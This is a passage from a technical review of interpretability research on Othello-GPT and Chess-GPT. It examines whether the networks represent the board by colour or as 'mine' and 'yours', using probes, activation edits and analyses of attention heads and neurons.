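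Neither observation shows what the probe computes. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rises as the hidden layer grows, although the formula needs only two hidden units for colour. This could be because the activations are noisy or because the probe also uses other features. At the start of his project, Nanda considered reverse-engineering one of the original non-linear probes but decided it would be too much trouble. The XOR explanation therefore remains a conjecture. One test would be to remove the direction that represents whose turn it is from the activations and see whether the non-linear probe's accuracy on colours falls to chance while it still recognises empty squares.

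These findings are consistent with the original study's measurements. Colour is a non-linear function of Othello-GPT's activations, and Nanda and colleagues describe their results as adding to the earlier work rather than contradicting it. But they reject the inference that the model must represent the board non-linearly because reading colour from its activations requires a non-linear probe.

### Smaller networks and other architectures

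Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network on random legal games and compared the two labellings. With absolute labels, linear probes scored between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer. With relative labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth, and stayed there. This result agrees with that of Nanda and colleagues, so it is unlikely to be specific to the one network that Li and colleagues released.

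Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read relative labels in all of these networks, even those with only one layer. Their accuracy at a given depth was similar whether or not more layers followed. After the first layer, for example, it was about the same in networks with one, four and eight layers. However, Hazineh and colleagues found no sign that the one-layer networks used relative labels to choose moves.

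Another replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), covers more kinds of network but doesn't compare the labels. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The paper reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and presents this as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes provided.

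The unsupervised test uses no labels for the state of a square, either absolute or relative. It learns a linear map from one model's final hidden states to another's. A second network learns to distinguish the mapped states from the real ones, and the map is adjusted until that network can no longer do so. The method then refines the map and measures how similar the aligned states are. In the paper's table of results, the similarities from this test range from 72.6% to 97.2%.

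High similarity at the final layer would also be weak evidence about the labels, because the states there are about to be turned into move predictions, and the legal moves are the same however a network stores the board. The models in this comparison were each trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games their top predictions were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard give some evidence that different architectures learn similar features from Othello, but none about whether those features are "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

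### Networks trained on two games

*MetaOthello* tests whether relative probes carry over from one game to another within a single network. Its networks have the same dimensions as Othello-GPT, and several were trained on an equal mix of ordinary Othello and a variant. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two end discs of a captured line. In DelFlank, a player must place a disc next to one of their own, and captured discs are removed instead of flipped. Iago keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

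Linear probes can read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in all of these games. To compare the games within a mixed network, the study trains a separate probe for each of the two games and measures the cosine similarity of the probes' directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip is about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For DelFlank it is about 0.67, and it rises above 0.90 in most layers after a rotation that aligns the two sets of directions.

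For Iago, the directions initially have a similarity of about 0.03, the same as random directions, but a rotation raises it to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gives only 0.68, so the freedom to choose a rotation doesn't account for the match. Probes for one game can also steer the network's predictions in the other nearly as well as the other game's own probes.

Relative probes transfer directly between games with similar rules, and after a rotation between games with different tokens, so the relative board isn't tied to one exact set of rules or one vocabulary. The study trained board probes only on relative labels, so it didn't test whether absolute labels would fail in the new games.

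As in Othello, the variants' rules for legal moves and captures treat the two players alike, which makes relative labels natural. A game in which Black and White captured differently would be a harder test, because the relative board alone would no longer determine the legal moves and a network would have more reason to track colour.

Other researchers have since adopted relative labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses them for its Othello boards because of the earlier probe results, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) defines the possible states of a square as CURRENT, OPPONENT and EMPTY. These papers show how widely the result has been accepted, but neither compares the two labellings again. Nanda and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues, and Garg compared them directly,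 using the network released by Li and colleagues and one trained independently. In each case, the linear probe succeeds only with relative labels.

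## Whether the model uses the player-relative board

A linear probe can read the player-relative board from Othello-GPT's activations, but the later layers might still compute the legal moves from other information. To find out, researchers edit the activations at the latest move, leave the move list unchanged, and check whether the predicted moves are legal on the edited board.

### Two ways to flip a disc

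Li and colleagues use their non-linear probe, whose labels are black, white and empty, to edit the network's internal vectors. Suppose Black is to move and they want to change the white disc on E6 to black. They pause the network at a starting layer and apply gradient descent to the vector at the latest move until the probe classifies E6 as black. The next layer partly reverses the change because the vectors at earlier moves still carry information about the old board, so the researchers repeat the edit after every layer up to the last. They got the best results by starting at layer 4, which means editing five layers.

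Nanda and colleagues replace the gradient descent with a single addition. A black disc is MINE when Black is to move, so they take the linear probe's weights for MINE on E6 and add a multiple of them at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\, w_{\text{E6, MINE}}$$

Only the strength $\alpha$ needs tuning. To turn the disc on E6 white when White is to move, the edit would use the same vector. Adding the EMPTY direction instead erases the disc.

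Both studies used benchmarks of 1,000 cases, each consisting of an unfinished game and a change to one square. The table gives the average number of errors per case, counting both illegal predictions and missing legal moves.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient descent, absolute labels | Vector addition, relative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

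The count includes as many predictions as there are legal moves, so every illegal move among them displaces a legal one and adds two errors. An average of 0.10 therefore means at most 50 of the 1,000 cases contained any mistake, compared with at most 60 for gradient descent. That difference is too small to favour either method. The gap for erasing is larger, but EMPTY means the same thing in both labellings.

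The edit works even when the edited position did not appear in training. On a second set of 1,000 cases, in which no legal sequence of moves leads to the edited board, Li and colleagues reduced the average error from 2.59 to 0.06.

They also edited one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effects were almost always those that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in a line, only the disc next to the new one mattered. Under the rules, if that disc becomes the mover's own, the move traps nothing in that line, whereas changing a later disc only shortens the line and leaves the move legal.

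The error count ignores how probable each move is. According to Baldwin, the edits in Nanda's original post gave newly legal moves much lower probabilities than moves that were already legal. A ranking doesn't show this difference as long as illegal moves rank even lower. Li and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities with an even spread over the legal moves, and found the same trend as in their error counts.

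### Why both labellings can produce a successful edit

These results show that the edits change something the network uses, but they don't show whether the network uses colours or relative labels. In any single position the side to move is fixed, so "make E6 black" and "make E6 mine" can describe the same target board. The error count only measures how well the network's predictions match the legal moves on that board.

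The gradient method may even work by changing the relative board. Suppose the non-linear probe computes colour as Nanda conjectured, by combining the relative label $r$ with the side to move $s$, so that $c = r \cdot s$. The colour then changes with the activations as follows:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x} = s\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x} + r\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

If the target is a black disc and Black is to move, $s = +1$ and the first term pushes the square towards MINE. If White is to move, $s = -1$ and the same term pushes it towards YOURS, which is the correct relative label for a black disc on White's turn. The probe would thus convert a target specified by colour into an edit of the player-relative board.

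The second term pushes the network's record of whose turn it is towards the other player, which also moves the probe's output closer to its target. This push should make little difference if the later layers compute the legal moves from the relative board alone. Gradient descent through a colour probe would then succeed even in a network that stores no colours. This explanation depends on the conjecture about what the probe computes. Researchers could test that conjecture by measuring how closely the gradient edits align with the MINE directions, but neither study reports this comparison.

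In another edit, Nanda and colleagues chose a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the probe's FLIPPED direction, to test whether the network would predict moves as if the disc had not flipped. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a weaker result than adding MINE or YOURS. The edit still shows that a direction can change the predictions without being a label for the disc's owner.

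Editing the board along a direction can work even if that direction doesn't match the network's own very closely. In *MetaOthello*, the probe for ordinary Othello could be used to edit DelFlank boards about as accurately as DelFlank's own probe, although the two probes' directions are only moderately similar.

### Evidence for the relative board

The form of the vector edit is better evidence that the model uses the player-relative board than the edit's error rate is. Each square has one MINE direction, and adding it produces a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. If the later layers read colour from a fixed direction, the same vector would push a disc towards the same colour on every turn. If the test cases included similar numbers of turns for each player, about half of the edits would then push the disc the wrong way, which is hard to reconcile with an average error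 of 0.10.

A useful control would be to add the BLACK or WHITE direction from a linear probe trained on absolute labels. Nanda and colleagues don't include this edit in their comparison. It would probably do little, because these probes barely separate black discs from white ones.

How much the simplicity of the edit matters depends on what counts as a representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a network contains a world model if a simple function maps its activations to the state of the world. Researchers have to decide in advance which functions count as simple, because a complicated function could itself do the computation they are attributing to the network. If only linear functions count, the relative board qualifies and the absolute board does not, but both qualify if functions with a hidden layer also count.

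### Replacing the whole board

Baldwin tested the relative board more severely by replacing the whole vector at the latest move. His network had the same design as Othello-GPT apart from an extra token for passes. He chose scores for MINE, YOURS and EMPTY on all 64 squares to represent a board from a different game. He then converted these scores into a vector of 512 numbers using the pseudo-inverse of the probe's weight matrix, which approximately reverses the probe. Finally, he overwrote the network's vector with this one after a single layer.

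Baldwin ran about 28,000 of these replacements and measured how much probability the network gave to illegal moves. The edits worked best after layers 4 and 5, although his probe was most accurate after layer 6. The later layers mostly restored the original board after an early replacement, while a late replacement removed intermediate results that the network needed to work out the legal moves. In an example with the replacement after layer 4, the predictions were imperfect but clearly separated legal moves from illegal ones.

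This experiment gives more direct evidence about the labels than flipping single discs does. The new vector contains only a relative board, so any separate record of colours in the old vector is lost. Later attention heads can still fetch information from earlier moves, but those moves belong to the old game, so they could supply whose turn it is but not the colours on the new board. At that depth, the network can therefore find most legal moves without a stored set of colours for the current position.

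### Looking for a second copy

Replacing the vector shows what is sufficient for predicting moves, but not whether the original vector also held another copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested for a second copy by removing the probe's directions after layer 5 and training a new linear probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%.

The paper calls 33% accuracy as good as random but doesn't explain how accuracy was scored. If every square counts equally, always answering "empty" would score above 33%, which suggests the retraining failed.

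If the three labels count equally, always giving the same answer scores one third. Even then, 33% is lower than expected, because removing two directions per square leaves 510 dimensions. These should still contain the number of moves played, which helps to predict whether a square is empty. They should also contain information about neighbouring squares, whose directions Baldwin found to be correlated. The linear probe that Nanda and colleagues trained on a random network scored similarly low, so the two results may share a problem in training or scoring. Separate accuracies for MINE, YOURS and EMPTY would help to explain the low scores.

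Even if the 33% is sound, it doesn't show that the network has only one copy of the board. Suppose the network writes the same relative label along two directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$. Its activations then contain

$$r\,v_1 + r\,v_2 = r\,(v_1 + v_2)$$

For a linear probe, this is a single signal along $v_1 + v_2$. If the probe learns that direction, removing it removes both copies, and the retrained probe detects nothing. The test can detect a second linear copy only if it differs from the first, for example by having different errors.

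It would also miss a separate record of colours, because the probe is retrained on relative labels. Linear probes fail on absolute labels, which rules out a full linear copy of the colours, but not a copy that only a non-linear probe can read. Researchers could remove the relative directions and then retrain non-linear probes on both labellings. If the original colour probe worked by combining the relative board with the turn, the retrained probe should be much less accurate on colours. If it were still accurate, the network would have to hold information about colours elsewhere. The paper reports only linear probes, and doesn't test whether removing the directions changes the predicted moves.

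### Which layers respond to an edit

Li and colleagues found that edits to the network's board representation can start too early or too late. The first layers have not yet formed a reliable representation, so editing there is risky. If the edits start only in the deepest layers, the probe decodes the new board but the network still predicts moves for the old one, because too few layers remain to use the change.

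Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream alongside the edit, or that later layers may undo the edit. Li and colleagues observed later layers undoing an edit to square C4. One layer after their first edit, the probe detected the old disc again, and only repeated edits made the change last.

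Editing one layer can also be enough. Baldwin flipped two discs at once with an edit after layer 4, and the new legal moves received about equal probability. He tuned the strength of the edit by hand for such examples, so they don't show how often one setting would work. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports almost no errors on 1,000 cases, even after changing several squares at once, but it also tries a range of strengths for each case, and it edits every layer. *MetaOthello* edits every layer too, and warns that this may push the activations further than necessary.

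Hazineh and colleagues tested single layers more systematically. They gave the network one of two possible next moves from a position, then changed the activations at one layer so that the linear probe read the board that would have followed the other move. If the network used the edited board, its scores for the next move should have resembled those it gives after receiving that other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probe was close to its most accurate there.

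Single edits in the last layers do nothing, which helps to show that the successful edits act through layers that process the edited board. If an added vector instead raised the scores of certain moves directly, because it resembled their output directions, it should work just as well in the last layers, where little computation separates the edit from the output.

In Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer networks, a linear probe can read a relative board, but editing that board did not change the predictions in the expected way, so a network does not necessarily use a board that a probe can read. However, the probe reads the vector after the only layer, where only the output matrix can respond to an edit. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the layer's MLP uses a board that its attention heads have just assembled. A four-layer network with one attention head behaved much like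 the eight-layer network, so a network does not have to be especially large to use the relative board.

### Edits that spill over to other squares

Editing one square can also change another. Baldwin flipped the disc on A1 from white to black in a position where this should not have affected the legal moves. The network gave too little probability to B4, which was still legal. When he read the board with the probe, the disc on B2 had also turned black, and the predictions matched this altered board. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so adding one partly adds the other.

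The overlap might occur because the network does not store neighbouring squares along fully separate directions, or because the probe uses B2 as a weak clue to A1, since their states often go together. In the second case, the error is in the measured direction, and the network could represent the squares more separately than the edits suggest.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects by adding a penalty for changing the probe's output on other squares. The penalty did not clearly help. With edits starting at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight.

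### Moves that come before the board

Late in a game, the network often seems to compute the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. Nanda and colleagues applied their linear probes after each layer to find the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct. They also applied the network's final output matrix after each layer to find where the top predictions first matched the legal moves. From around move 30, the predictions sometimes matched the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board was correct, and this became more common as the game went on.

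Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is a demanding standard. A probe with 99.5% accuracy on each square and independent errors would get the whole board right only about 73% of the time ($0.995^{64}$). Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser standards, one requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct and the other requiring only the squares that make each legal move possible. The moves still came first in some late positions.

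They suggest that the network may use simpler rules near the end of a game. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move. The network could combine EMPTY with a feature such as whether the player's own discs surround the square. This rule would still use relative labels but would not require the full board. Their probes also become less accurate late in the game. The network may stop computing an exact board because simpler rules are enough, or it may use simpler rules because the exact board has become too hard to compute.

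The network still makes some use of the board, however. In 1,000 positions after move 30, adding the probe's directions reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues propose that simple rules and the board may both contribute to the prediction, or that early layers make a rough guess which later layers refine using the board. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had less effect late in the game, and suspected that the network then relies on surface statistics. But they edited only one layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited several, and a single-layer edit may be too weak to override moves the network has already computed.

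## How the model tracks the turn and computes the board

If Othello-GPT's later layers choose moves from a player-relative board, its earlier layers have to build that board from the move list. With only eight layers, the network can't replay a game of up to 60 moves and flip discs after each one, as an ordinary program would. Researchers have identified several parts of the process it uses instead, and most of these parts distinguish the side to move from its opponent rather than Black from White.

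### Attention to one player's moves

Many of Othello-GPT's attention heads attend almost only to every second move. Nanda and colleagues report that in the first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend to the current player's moves, and heads 1, 3 and 8 to the opponent's. Each head switches between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in their eight-layer network, and even in a single-layer one. The table gives the percentage of attention heads of each type in the eight-layer network.

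| Layer | Moves by the side to move | Moves by the opponent | Latest one or two moves | First move | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
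| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 24.2 |

These figures are rough. Each layer has eight heads, so a simple count would give multiples of 12.5%, and the paper doesn't explain values such as 87.0%. It also states that the first four layers contain only the two main types, which the table contradicts for layers 1 and 2. Still, heads that follow one player's moves clearly dominate layers 3 to 6 and make up only about a quarter of the last two layers. Hazineh and colleagues suggest the relative board is largely complete by layer 5.

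These heads are well suited to relative labels. Suppose a player places a disc at move $i$, nobody flips it and nobody passes. After move $t$, its relative label is

$$r_t = (-1)^{t-i+1}$$

If $t-i$ is even, the player who placed the disc also made the latest move, so the disc is YOURS. If $t-i$ is odd, the disc is MINE. The label depends only on how far back the move is. A head that attends to moves at odd distances can therefore mark all their squares as MINE, and a head that attends to even distances can mark them as YOURS, without any information about who is Black.

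The attention of the heads in Othello-GPT forms a chequerboard when plotted with one row for each point in the game and one column for each move. The heads switch between Black's moves and White's as the turn changes. To compute colours, a network could use heads that attend to Black's moves, the odd-numbered ones, throughout the game, and their attention would form solid columns. Nanda and colleagues take the chequerboard as further evidence that the network computes the board in relative terms.

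### How flips enter the calculation

A disc may no longer belong to the player who placed it, because later moves can flip it. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect flips. Its F1 score rises from 74.8 at their first measuring point to 97.1 at the sixth, then falls to 96.3 at the last. They describe this feature, FLIPPED, as unexpected and as a hint about how the network computes the rest of the board.

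FLIPPED is useful because a flipped disc is labelled YOURS, just like a newly placed one. Let $j$ be the latest move that placed or flipped the disc. If nobody has passed since, then

$$r_t = (-1)^{t-j+1}$$

The network therefore only needs to find a disc's latest flip and determine whether it was an odd or even number of moves ago, without counting all of the disc's flips.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the effect of a single flip on the relative board. In each of 1,000 positions, they compared a move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move that leaves that disc alone. Under the update rule, the disc should be YOURS after the flip and MINE after the other move. The probe's score for MINE minus its score for YOURS differed by about 14 between the two cases, a very large gap for scores that go through a softmax. The probe had seen most of these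 games in training, so the result illustrates how the network represents a flip but doesn't test how well the probe generalises.

### A circuit that copies labels forward

A bachelor's thesis project proposed that the attention heads use this information in a "previous colour circuit", where they copy each disc's label from earlier places in the move list. An unflipped disc's label alternates with each move. Heads that attend to the opponent's moves, an even number of moves back, should therefore copy the label unchanged, while heads that attend to the mover's own moves should reverse it.

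The heads' weights largely matched this prediction, and FLIPPED had the strongest effect on the label they wrote. Most heads also attend less to distant moves, so a disc's latest flip tends to have the most influence. The result resembles a weighted vote over earlier boards, which can correct mistakes in any one of them. In one game, the network's first layers wrongly labelled the disc on D3 YOURS at move 19, before taking that move's flips into account. The attention heads changed the label to MINE, probably because move 16 had flipped the disc. A neuron in the same layer then marked D3 as FLIPPED and YOURS, because move 19 captured it again.

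To test the circuit, the project's author kept only the parts of the activations along the MINE, YOURS and FLIPPED directions, plus an average vector. Across 64,000 games, the attention layers' output gave the same label as the full activations for 81.8% of discs. With FLIPPED alone, agreement was 76.8%. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square, but varied so much that the author called the circuit a rough approximation.

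The author also proposed that individual neurons compute the flips, each following a rule such as "a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 captures the diagonal up to C2". To test this, the author kept the neurons whose rules applied to a move and set all the others to their average activation. If the theory were right, the network would still have flipped the right discs, but it did no better than when every neuron was set to its average, except in later layers where the method left many neurons untouched. The author concluded that the theory was wrong, but said the code might contain a bug.

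### Editing the turn

None of the formulas above includes the turn, so the network could build the relative board without it. Baldwin nevertheless found, in a student report, that changing the turn changes the board the network represents. He trained linear probes on his own network to predict whether Black or White moves next, with labels that account for passes. The probes were over 99% accurate, and their directions for the two players were nearly opposite. The accuracy alone is weak evidence, because the move number is enough to give the right answer until someone passes.

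Baldwin then edited the turn by adding a large multiple of the "Black to play" direction after layer 1 in a position with White to move. The network now predicted Black's legal moves, along with two illegal ones that it rated just as probable. The network's board changed to fit the new turn only over the middle layers, and it did not exactly match the true board with MINE and YOURS swapped. In a more complex position, an edit after layer 3 still produced a fairly coherent board.

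A network that works with relative labels throughout should respond to these edits differently from one that stores colours and converts them late.

| Edit to the turn | Relative board throughout | Colours stored, then converted late |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | Later layers rebuild the board for the other player | Colours stay the same, and the conversion swaps every MINE and YOURS |
| After layer 3 | The swap is less complete, because part of the board already exists | Same result as after layer 1 |
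| After the relative board is complete, but before a late conversion | Little effect on the predicted moves | The predictions switch to the other player |

Baldwin's examples fit relative labels better. The board changes gradually, and he is surprised that the network recovers so well from an edit as late as layer 3. If the conversion happened late, recovering from that edit should be no harder than recovering from an earlier one. The imperfect boards are weaker evidence, because a large added vector can also disturb unrelated features.

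The attention heads may explain why the edit works. To attend to the right player's moves, a head needs a signal for whether the current place in the list is odd or even. If the turn direction carries this signal, reversing it at the latest move would make the heads that follow the mover's own moves attend to the opponent's instead, and vice versa. Labels written after the edit would then be swapped but earlier ones would not, leaving the board partly wrong. Editing the turn at every place in the list would test this explanation, because each move's relation to the others would be unchanged and the board should therefore change much less.

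### What happens after a pass

A head that selects moves by their distance produces parity labels, which go wrong after a forced pass. If players pass $k$ times between moves $j$ and $t$, the correct label is

$$r_t = (-1)^{t-j+1+k}$$

After a single pass, distance alone gives the wrong label for every disc that last changed before the pass. The heads don't seem to adjust for this. The thesis project found that their attention patterns barely vary between games, although an average over many games could hide changes after a rare event such as a pass. If the heads don't adjust, another part of the network has to correct the labels.

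Sources disagree about whether passes have a token. Nanda and colleagues count 60 tokens, while Nanda's original post and Cao and colleagues count 61, including one for passing. The games don't appear to use a pass token. Cao and colleagues used 990,623 random games, each with exactly 60 moves and no pass token. When a player has to pass, the record shows two moves in a row by the other player. Li and colleagues trained their network on a different collection, but its input has room for only 59 moves, one short of a full game without pass tokens. Garg found that the network's top prediction is nearly always legal after an unmarked pass, which would be surprising if its training games had marked passes.

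None of these sources reports how often passes occur, but figures from Cao and colleagues set an upper limit. They had the network generate 1,000 games and examined 56 positions in each, or 56,000 in total. They removed positions that followed an illegal move and those where the player to move had to pass, leaving 54,766. Passes therefore account for at most 1,234 of the positions examined (2.2%), or about 1.2 per game, not counting any in the last few moves.

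Garg's result shows that the network doesn't just apply the rule for legal moves to a board with parity labels. Right after a pass, those labels describe the board from the perspective of the player who has no legal move, so applying the rule would produce no moves. The network could still use parity labels if it had a fallback, such as computing the other player's captures when the expected player has none. Late in the game, few squares are empty, so even a crude guess would often be legal.

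To find out which labelling the network follows, researchers could train a probe on games without passes and then compare its output with both labellings in positions after an odd number of passes. They would also need to specify whether MINE refers to the player who has to pass or the one who moves instead, because this determines which labelling the score supports. Cao and colleagues take the turn from a replay of each game rather than from the move number, and their probe classifies 99.4% of squares correctly after layer 5. But they don't report a separate score for positions after a pass, and they exclude positions where a player has to pass from their classification of illegal moves.

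The probe's overall accuracy of 99.4% may still be high enough to rule out a network that uses only parity labels. With such a network, the probe would misread nearly every disc after an odd number of passes, or about five sixths of the squares in a late position. For the total error to be only 0.6%, these positions could make up no more than about 0.7% of the data, or roughly four positions in every ten games. The real share may well be higher, because a single pass at move 50 can leave parity reversed for most of the remaining moves.

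The move after a pass is also evidence of the pass, because it is often legal only for the player who would not normally move next. Cao and colleagues show that the network's activations contain this kind of information. They replaced single moves with illegal ones and trained a linear probe to distinguish four kinds of move: legal moves, moves to occupied squares, moves that capture nothing for either player, and moves that only the opponent could make. The probe was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network could use this distinction to detect an earlier pass, but the experiment doesn't test whether it does.

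### Neurons that detect captures

Once the network has a relative board, neurons in its later layers can detect legal moves. Neuron 1393 in layer 5, which led Nanda to relative labels, responds to discs on D1 and E2 (he numbers the columns from 0) whose colours swap between odd and even moves. Nanda compared the neuron's input weights with the probe's directions and found a simpler description of the pattern it detects, in which C0 is EMPTY, D1 is YOURS and E2 is MINE. This pattern makes C0 a legal move, because a disc there would trap the one on D1.

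With relative labels, one neuron can detect this capture for both players, while colour labels would require a separate neuron for each. There are 960 capturing patterns for the 60 playable squares, counting every direction and length, so a network that used colours would have to recognise 1,920. Othello-GPT has enough neurons for that, but neuron 1393 responds on both players' turns.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searches for such neurons by training a decision tree for each neuron on 6,000 games. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the relative board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree is at most four yes-or-no questions deep. In layer 5, the trees explain more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the output of their trees, the network still predicted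 legal moves accurately. Replacing them with their average activations sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

The researchers also switched off the neurons linked to a particular capture. When that capture made a move legal, the move's probability fell by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.031 when a different capture made the same move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different capture made the move legal. The neurons thus help make these moves probable, but in most cases other parts of the network keep the moves fairly probable without them.

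This search can't show that relative labels describe the neurons better than colours, because the trees receive only relative labels. A tree that also had the turn as an input could use colours by checking the turn first, though that would leave fewer questions about the board. Training trees on each labelling would give a direct comparison.

### Is the network a collection of heuristics?

The automatic search extends a 2024 project whose members argued that Othello-GPT probably has no compact algorithm for computing the board, only many independent rules of thumb. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as YOURS. This rule is often right, because a move must capture something, and the captured discs become the property of the player who has just moved. But it doesn't check who owned the discs on B4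 and C4, so later layers sometimes have to correct it.

Other findings also suggest that the model computes the board with many unreliable rules. The probe's reading for a square often rises and falls from layer to layer, as one would expect if each rule pushed it up or down. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges usually become playable late. The project's members said they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside these rules.

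One reply is that an exact algorithm can also look like a collection of unrelated rules when it runs in parallel. A circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps consists of many simple checks, none of which looks like addition. The 960 capturing patterns likewise follow from one short rule, applied to different squares and directions. The transformer's design also encourages approximations. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the model completes the boards for previous moves too late to build the current one from them.

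*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* offers some evidence that the features representing the board are related to one another. Its probe learns one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines them to score statements such as "D4 is MINE". It reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for an ordinary linear probe. Most of this reduction is possible without shared structure, because an ordinary probe has three directions per square and needs only two. Dropping the third leaves 65,536 weights, and the shared structure reduces that number by only about 14%. The learned square vectors also reflect the rows and columns of the board, which would not be necessary if each square had its own separate rule.

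The network's behaviour is compatible with either view. When Cao and colleagues sampled moves from its predicted probabilities, 885 of 1,000 games contained no illegal move. An exact algorithm would make no mistakes, but a network could also approximate one imperfectly. They also cite Vafa and colleagues, who studied a version trained on championship games. That network can treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that leads to the same board, so its predictions depend on move order as well as the position. The network trained on random games did not show this problem, which suggests that its rules, even if they are heuristics, combine into a usable representation of the board.

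## Chess models and general language models

In chess, White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down it, while Othello has no such difference between the players. This is a reason for a network trained on chess games to track colour, and it does not apply to Othello-GPT. The evidence about whether chess networks label pieces by player or by colour is also less clear than the evidence for Othello-GPT.

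### Chess-GPT

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen trained transformers to predict the next character in PGN, the standard text notation for chess games ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). The networks have 8 or 16 layers, the same width as Othello-GPT, and a vocabulary of 32 characters. Some learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess, and another from 5 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish. The 16-layer network trained on human games produces legal moves 99.8% of the time.

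In PGN, a move number and a full stop come before each of White's moves, so the text shows whose turn it is. Chess players can't pass, so parity labels and player-relative labels always match.

Karvonen's linear probe sorts each square into 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. He trained it on the activations at every full stop, where the network is about to predict a move by White. The probe classified 99.2% of squares correctly over 10,000 games for the network trained on Stockfish's games, and 98.6% for the 16-layer network trained on human games. Probes on networks with random weights reached about 71%. A linear probe trained on the labels "white" and "black" at both players' moves reached only 86%.

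Karvonen concluded that Chess-GPT represents pieces as "mine" and "yours". He guesses that it does so because it learns one "program" for predicting a move from a board and reuses it for both players, but he did not test this explanation.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's. The best probes were 99.6% accurate for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer one, compared with about 75% for random networks. Many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of a game, which could make the task too easy. But when *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* left out empty squares and pieces that had not moved, a linear probe's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

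### What the gap between the two probes shows

The evidence for relative labels is the 86% accuracy of the colour probe trained on both players' turns. If the network stored colours linearly, this probe should have done about as well as the one trained only on White's turns, which reached 99.2%. The 99.2% alone doesn't distinguish relative labels from colour labels, because the two coincide on White's turns.

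Karvonen's post does not say which network the 86% came from, so the two figures in that comparison may belong to different networks. The probes also read activations at different characters, a full stop before White's moves and a space before Black's. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* notes that some characters in a PGN string carry little linearly readable information about the board. If the network's activations are less informative at the spaces, a probe trained on both characters would lose accuracy whatever labels it used.

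It is also harder to say what a failed colour probe should score in chess. Suppose a probe recognises every empty square and every kind of piece but tosses a coin for the colour. It would score 75% on the full starting board and 86% once 18 pieces remain:

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{18}{64} \approx 0.86$$

The 86% therefore looks like the Othello result, but a chess probe should do better than guessing colours at random. A piece on e1 or e2 is usually white and a piece on e7 or e8 is usually black, so a probe can learn these tendencies separately for each square and get many colours right without reading any colour from the network. This suggests that something besides the labels may have lowered Karvonen's figure.

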